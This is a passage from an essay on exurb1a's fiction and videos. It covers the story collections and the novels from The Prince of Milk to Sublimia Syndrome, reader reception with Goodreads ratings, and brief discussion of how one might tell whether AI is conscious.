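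The story is more convincing as a case about research. A mind could plausibly discover a fact it can't live with, and Aleph's advice doesn't depend on what the fact is. The mInds lose very little by being patient, because they don't age, but mortals who took the advice would have to leave the answer to their descendants.

exurb1a's earlier timeline of the human future had the title "Humanity: Good Ending". Whether the mInds' story has a good ending for humanity depends on the question that the whole collection is about. If the mInds are conscious, humans died out and left behind children who did very well. If they aren't, the garden has nobody in it to enjoy the view.

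### How anyone would know

Another video, "How Will We Know When AI is Conscious?", deals with the question in the present day. A post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length, recommends it as a lighthearted introduction for friends who are new to the subject. The poster of *video essay how will we know when ai is conscious* was pleased that the video avoids the common mistake of thinking AI can be dangerous only if it is conscious. A chess program can win without wanting to, and a more capable system could do damage without wanting to.

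One commenter there thought the video still confuses consciousness with agency, the capacity to pursue goals. Something could be awake and have a sense of self without intending much. A second commenter replied that people already know how to build software agents but can "hardly even define consciousness", and that nobody has a "qualiometer", an instrument for detecting experience. Both points seem right, and together they count against treating a machine's competence as a sign that it is conscious.

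The machine's statements about itself aren't much better evidence. A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about feelings, so it would probably talk about feelings whether it had any or not. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel devotes a chapter of *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, to this kind of mimicry. He opens the book by claiming that AI systems might be as richly conscious as people within five to thirty years, under a heading stating that experts don't know and "All Is Fog". In an afterword written eight years earlier, exurb1a is similarly uncertain but more cheerful, writing that not knowing is part of the fun because people get to study consciousness "as conscious monkeys from the inside".

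### What readers made of the collection

The collection averages about 4.4 stars on Goodreads, where 55 per cent of its ratings are five stars and fewer than 3 per cent are one or two.

Reviewers who came to the book without the videos were more divided. The Lunar Flaneur reviewer, who borrowed it after Amazon kept recommending it, found it "not bad" but not worth recommending. They thought many of the characters and themes were cynical and "at times, mean-spirited", and gave the teleporter and the suicidal machines as examples. The criticism is fair to "The Menagerie", which is mean on purpose, but less fair to a story in which a speech saves a civilisation. Another blogger, at Howling Frog, tried the book on a colleague's recommendation, liked it a good deal and appreciated that the future wasn't "especially nice". On the book-tracking site StoryGraph, itshaldun gave it four out of five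 and preferred the stories about the self.

The most detailed complaint on Goodreads concerns the prose. The reviewer objected that exurb1a explains things anyone can look up, such as X-rays and leptons, but names invented objects without describing them, so readers have little idea what anything looks like. This matters less in a thought experiment than in a story about a galactic empire, because readers have to believe in the empire to be sorry when it ends.

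Another reader, Sam, encountered machine learning as an academic subject while reading the stories. Sam wrote in January 2019 that the book had helped make it a career choice, so the dedication may have reached at least one of its intended readers.

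## The novels, from The Prince of Milk to Sublimia Syndrome

The Goodreads reviewer who wanted less explaining and more scenery in *The Fifth Science* could say the same of the novels, which are between about 200 and 430 pages long. Quite a few readers couldn't keep the characters apart over that length, but it also gives exurb1a room for arguments between characters who can't all be right.

The first book, though, was a story collection, *The Bridge to Lucy Dunne* (2016). A Goodreads reader reviewing a later book named it among their few favourites of 2017, mainly because exurb1a is "such a damn good storyteller".

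Book Notification lists *Poems for the Lost Because I'm Lost Too* (2022), a book of verse, as exurb1a's third collection. Its blurb describes it as "an unlikely bestseller, so unlikely that it isn't a bestseller at all" and offers answers to why bad things happen to good people and how the universe came from nothing. exurb1a raises much the same questions in the absurdism video before advertising the poems.

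Four of the five novels are easy to identify, but the title of the fifth is unconfirmed. The fifth is unlikely to be the second part of *Logic Beach*, which readers were still waiting for in October 2024. The count of five may be wrong, although Goodreads also lists eight books by exurb1a.

### The Prince of Milk

In *The Prince of Milk* (2017), three gods live unnoticed in Wilthail, an English village with flower shows and the occasional divorce. According to the Goodreads blurb, beings called arbiters kept reality in order until some of them got into a love triangle, and an old grudge is about to resurface in the village. The story runs from prehistory to the distant future and includes a talking cat, conscious atoms and dead people who come back as mannequins. The villagers have all lived many times before but can't remember it.

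The novel's main question, also in the blurb, is whether the world is a garden or a gutter. One of the epigraphs, "Time will perfect matter", comes from Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelics who thought that the universe keeps producing more novelty. The opposing force is entropy, the physicists' measure of disorder, which never falls overall in a closed system. A reader describes the plot as "a cosmic throwdown" between the two. In real physics, novelty and entropy can increase together. A garden grows by using sunlight, and the total disorder of the sun and the garden rises as it does. As far as anyone knows, disorder wins eventually, but there is time for many complex things to form first.

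One character explains the problem of evil to a woman named Jennifer. A God who could remove evil but chooses not to isn't all-loving, and a God who wants to remove it but can't isn't all-powerful. Either way, the speaker concludes, he is not truly God "and there's nothing to be frightened of". The argument is very old, and so are believers' replies to it, such as the claim that free choice is worth the evil some people choose. Whatever one thinks of the rest, the conclusion that there is nothing to fear is a mistake. The village has three gods and a grudge to contend with, and a god with great power and limited love is a good reason to be frightened.

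exurb1a added notes at the end on the scientific theories behind the plot. One reader liked them best of anything in the book and came away with a reading list that included Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), a novel about people who live as software.

Most of the complaints are about the cast. A devoted viewer of the channel counted about ten main characters, thought six would be enough, and admitted that their four-star rating was partly for the author. Another reader gave up a quarter of the way through with no idea what was going on, and a third reader had forgotten reading the book. A fourth reader, who was having an existential crisis in a small English country town while reading about the same thing, gave it ten out of ten.

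### Logic Beach

*Logic Beach: Part I* (2017) followed nine months later. The mathematician Polly Hare has vanished, leaving behind a cat, a scarf and a theory that could finish off physics. Her husband Benjamin, an archaeologist, searches for her and fills a notebook with letters. The other chapters take place thousands of years later in Arcadia, a digital world where people smell light and eat music. Argie, who lives on the lowest level, the Ape Cellar, is trying to reach her daughter higher up. Neither Benjamin nor Argie can be sure that the person they are looking for wants to come home.

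The blurb asks why logic is built into nature. A reader called Terje rejected the premise, invoking Heisenberg and arguing that chaos and randomness "must" be fundamental. Randomness is fundamental in the usual reading of quantum mechanics, but not in pilot-wave theory, which another reader had to look up for *The Prince of Milk*. In that theory, particles always have definite positions and nothing happens at random, yet the predictions are the same. Randomness wouldn't remove logic anyway, since a coin that lands unpredictably still can't land both heads and tails on the same toss.

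Some philosophers would say that logic is a condition for describing anything consistently rather than something built into nature, so no universe could break it and there is nothing to explain. Polly Hare would still have a puzzle, because a perfectly consistent universe could have been too messy for any short equation to describe, and nobody knows why this one isn't.

The novel also suggests that time travel might be possible inside a simulation, because the simulator knows what everyone will do. Jacob Williams objects in a Goodreads review that, in general, the simulator can only know what happens on Friday by running the program up to Friday. If it then goes back to Monday and shows a woman that she will miss a train on Friday, it has changed Monday, and she can leave the house earlier. She saw the Friday of a different run, in which nobody showed her anything. For a vision to come true,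 seeing it would have to cause the events it shows, say by upsetting her so much that she leaves late. Williams suspects that very few visions would do this.

exurb1a's own claim for the genre, quoted by another reviewer, is modest. Science fiction is "usually terrible at predicting the future" but can sometimes say something about the present. Several readers agreed to the extent of preferring Benjamin's letters to Arcadia. The same reviewer explained why the future chapters fell flat: readers who don't know what is possible in a world can't be surprised by what happens there. A weapon introduced as the final solution, for example, fails about a minute later.

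A reader recognised Arcadia as a development of the channel's video "Humanity: Good Ending". The novel ends on a cliffhanger but has no known second part, and Book Notification lists it as a standalone.

### Geometry for Ocelots

*Geometry for Ocelots* is a more ambitious novel, and a complete one. It came out in early summer 2021, and Goodreads lists the date as 31 May. BookWyrm's date of 31 July is too late, because readers were already reviewing the book on Goodreads on 5 June.

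By this time people know almost everything. They take the form of saintly animals and spend their days on meditation and drugs, in a paradise that hides dark secrets. But the galaxy is running out of resources, and two royal siblings go to war over what to do. The empress, a holy woman, puts her faith in spiritual salvation, while her brother, an alcoholic university dean, trusts in technology. A troubled young girl may be an ancient prophet returned.

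The empress's case is stronger than it would be in our universe, because the novel turns Buddhist ideas into places. In Buddhism, samsara is the cycle of birth and death, and nibbana, the Pali word for nirvana, is release from it. In the novel, Samsara is the ordinary three-dimensional world, Vex is a four-dimensional world close by, and Nibbana is a fabled world with five dimensions. Characters do see higher dimensions, so salvation might be a real place, and looking for it is a reasonable response to a shortage. But her case is weakened by the fact that this civilisation is already very religious and has run short anyway. Either all that meditation hasn't made people want less, or someone out of sight is bearing the burden of it.

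The dean can point to the same civilisation as a success for technology, since people needed more than prayer to spread across a galaxy. Further inventions might make the remaining resources last longer or help people find more, but this wouldn't help for long if demand keeps growing. Suppose consumption has always risen by 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years. Each 35-year period then uses as much as all earlier history put together. When half of the galaxy's resources are gone, the other half will last 35 years, and a second galaxy would last only 35 more.

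Both siblings turn out to be "gravely mistaken", as the blurb says. Readers broadly agree on what exurb1a recommends instead. In the blog post *Book Review*, draftcorgi describes the choice facing every intelligent civilisation as "self-moderation or extinction" and adds that compassion and love must be enough. A StoryGraph reader thought the message was to consume less and look for happiness within, which would make the empress at least half right.

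The siblings each promise a way out of the shortage, while moderation means living within it, so it isn't a compromise between their plans. The Buddha taught moderation as a middle way between indulgence and self-punishment. One line readers quote is "The house was burning down, but we were so enjoying the glow". It resembles a parable in the Lotus Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, in which children are too absorbed in their games to leave a burning house.

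This answer has two difficulties. Using half as much of a supply that doesn't renew itself only makes it last twice as long, and a planet that cuts back alone mostly leaves more for the others. Somebody has to decide who gives up what, which may be why the plot turns to politics about three-quarters of the way through, when a character explains the evils of capitalism. One reader enjoyed the book until that point and thought the lecture derailed it. But moderation is poor advice for people who have too little, and another much-quoted line is about a society that builds spaceships while its population starves.

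exurb1a takes up the politics directly in the afterword. Utopian thinking burned people so badly in the last century that utopia is now a dirty word, but people "must, must, must start dreaming again" of a society "where no one is trodden on and everyone can eat". exurb1a has no patience with anyone who calls today's inequalities necessary, and thinks the same people would have defended feudalism. That is unfair to some of the sceptics. Many of them would like everyone to eat and are afraid of what planners will do to get there, which is how people were burned the first time. It is also an odd thing to read after a novel about a rotten paradise. The two fit together if the trouble with the paradise was its luxury, because food and dignity for everyone is a much smaller request than permanent bliss.

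In an author's note, exurb1a claims that the book has "literally zero useful science" and no useful theology. One reader was angry about its handling of time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks in relativity. Another disagreed with the note about the theology, finding it useful enough to write down a good deal of it.

Opinions of the novel vary more than its scores suggest. draftcorgi, who admits to not being well read, called the ending one of the most satisfying in any science fiction novel so far, and defended the thin characters by arguing that they repeat historical patterns and don't need much motive. The reader who disliked the capitalism lecture was still moved by the last chapter. A reviewer on BookWyrm thought that "in some sense none of it matters" by the end, and that this might be the point. That would be hard to reconcile with the afterword, where exurb1a plainly thinks that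 what people do about hunger matters.

The most personal BookWyrm review is by a reader who was questioning their Christian faith when they read the book. They saw its flaws, but its picture of a universe that is mysterious and still worthwhile helped them accept becoming agnostic, and they doubted they could have let go of their old beliefs without it. A passage quoted on Goodreads may suggest why the book affected such a reader. In it, someone spends decades searching a beach for the truth, finds a message in a bottle, opens it with shaking hands and sees that both sides of the paper are blank.

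Another BookWyrm reader gave the book two stars because an intriguing setting "quickly fell apart" into a ramshackle plot with a dozen paper-thin characters, and because exurb1a seemed uncommitted to any of the ideas. A Goodreads reviewer, who wished they had spent the money on cat litter, complained instead that the book pushed its message too hard: "WE GET IT. MODERATION." They could both be right, since the moral is explicit and the metaphysics is loose. Several people also objected to how much the characters drink, though characters who lack moderation make sense in a novel about it.

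### Sublimia Syndrome

In *Sublimia Syndrome* (2025), people have lived among the stars for almost a million years, forgotten the Earth and worked out the laws of nature. The one great unknown is who the Big Sisters were. Before they disappeared, they left ruins on countless worlds, universe factories, mountains that travel in time and dictionaries of exactly the right words. Five seekers, thousands of years apart, try to come to terms with them. Each has a separate story, and characters from the earlier stories return in the last.

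The blurb calls the Sisters "the once-great true adults", which casts everyone else as children wondering where the adults went. The question driving the seekers is whether people can live without finding out. One narrator concludes that people are flawed and that "some things will always be beyond understanding". The narrator thinks anyone who could live with both truths would never again be surprised by a disaster or disappointed when a revelation failed to arrive.

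The second half of that is more convincing than the first. People who expect no final answer won't be disappointed when none comes. But people who know that disasters happen don't know which one is coming or when, and someone who has accepted mortality can still be devastated by bad news.

It can also be hard to tell an unanswerable question from one that hasn't been answered yet. The minds at the end of *The Fifth Science* kept working on a message they couldn't bear to read until eventually they could. They would have been wrong to decide that it would always be beyond them. The seekers have more reason to think their question is unanswerable, because it is partly about history. Evidence of who built something can be lost for good, whereas laws of nature can still be tested after a million years.

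exurb1a had apparently promised that this book would be more pretentious than the others, since a reader reported with satisfaction that it was. There are jokes to let the air out. When a character declares that minds consist of ideas, ideas consist of words and language was therefore the first technology, the narrator suggests that it was fire. "Because you're an idiot," the character replies. Readers found the book comforting, and one was surprised to get a happy ending, or something like one, from exurb1a. An admirer did find the writing "a bit on the nose" in places.

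### How the books find readers

The exurb1a video "I've written a new book and I hope you hate it" most likely advertises *Geometry for Ocelots*, although the mirror site's list of videos is undated and doesn't identify the book. The video comes directly after "Buddhism is Kinda Out There, Man", which suits a novel set in Samsara, and in March 2022 a Goodreads reviewer of the novel described finding it through a YouTube video in which exurb1a talked about having written a book. The advertised book could also be *Poems for the Lost*. *Sublimia Syndrome* is too late, because fourteen more videos had followed the announcement by July 2025.

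Some readers find the books in other ways. One bought *Geometry for Ocelots* in a Kindle sale because of the cover, and others had a recommendation from a friend or cousin. The books are also cheap, and *Logic Beach* cost about four dollars in 2020. Library copies are harder to find, but Texas A&M University Libraries have a copy of the poems as well.

Professional critics have written little about the novels. Nearly all the discussion is on personal blogs and readers' sites, so Goodreads ratings are the best available measure of their reception. The ratings below are from around the start of 2026.

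| Novel | Ratings | Average | Five stars | One or two stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Prince of Milk* | 3,199 | 4.2 | 46% | 4% |
| *Logic Beach: Part I* | 1,169 | 4.3 | 49% | 3% |
| *Geometry for Ocelots* | 2,218 | 4.4 | 57% | 4% |
| *Sublimia Syndrome* | 149 | 4.7 | 73% | 0% |

The average rating rises with every novel. exurb1a may well be improving, and several reviewers call the latest novel the best. But the rise may also come from a change in who is rating the books. People who disliked *The Prince of Milk* had little reason to buy three more, and the first 149 people to rate the latest novel were probably waiting for it.
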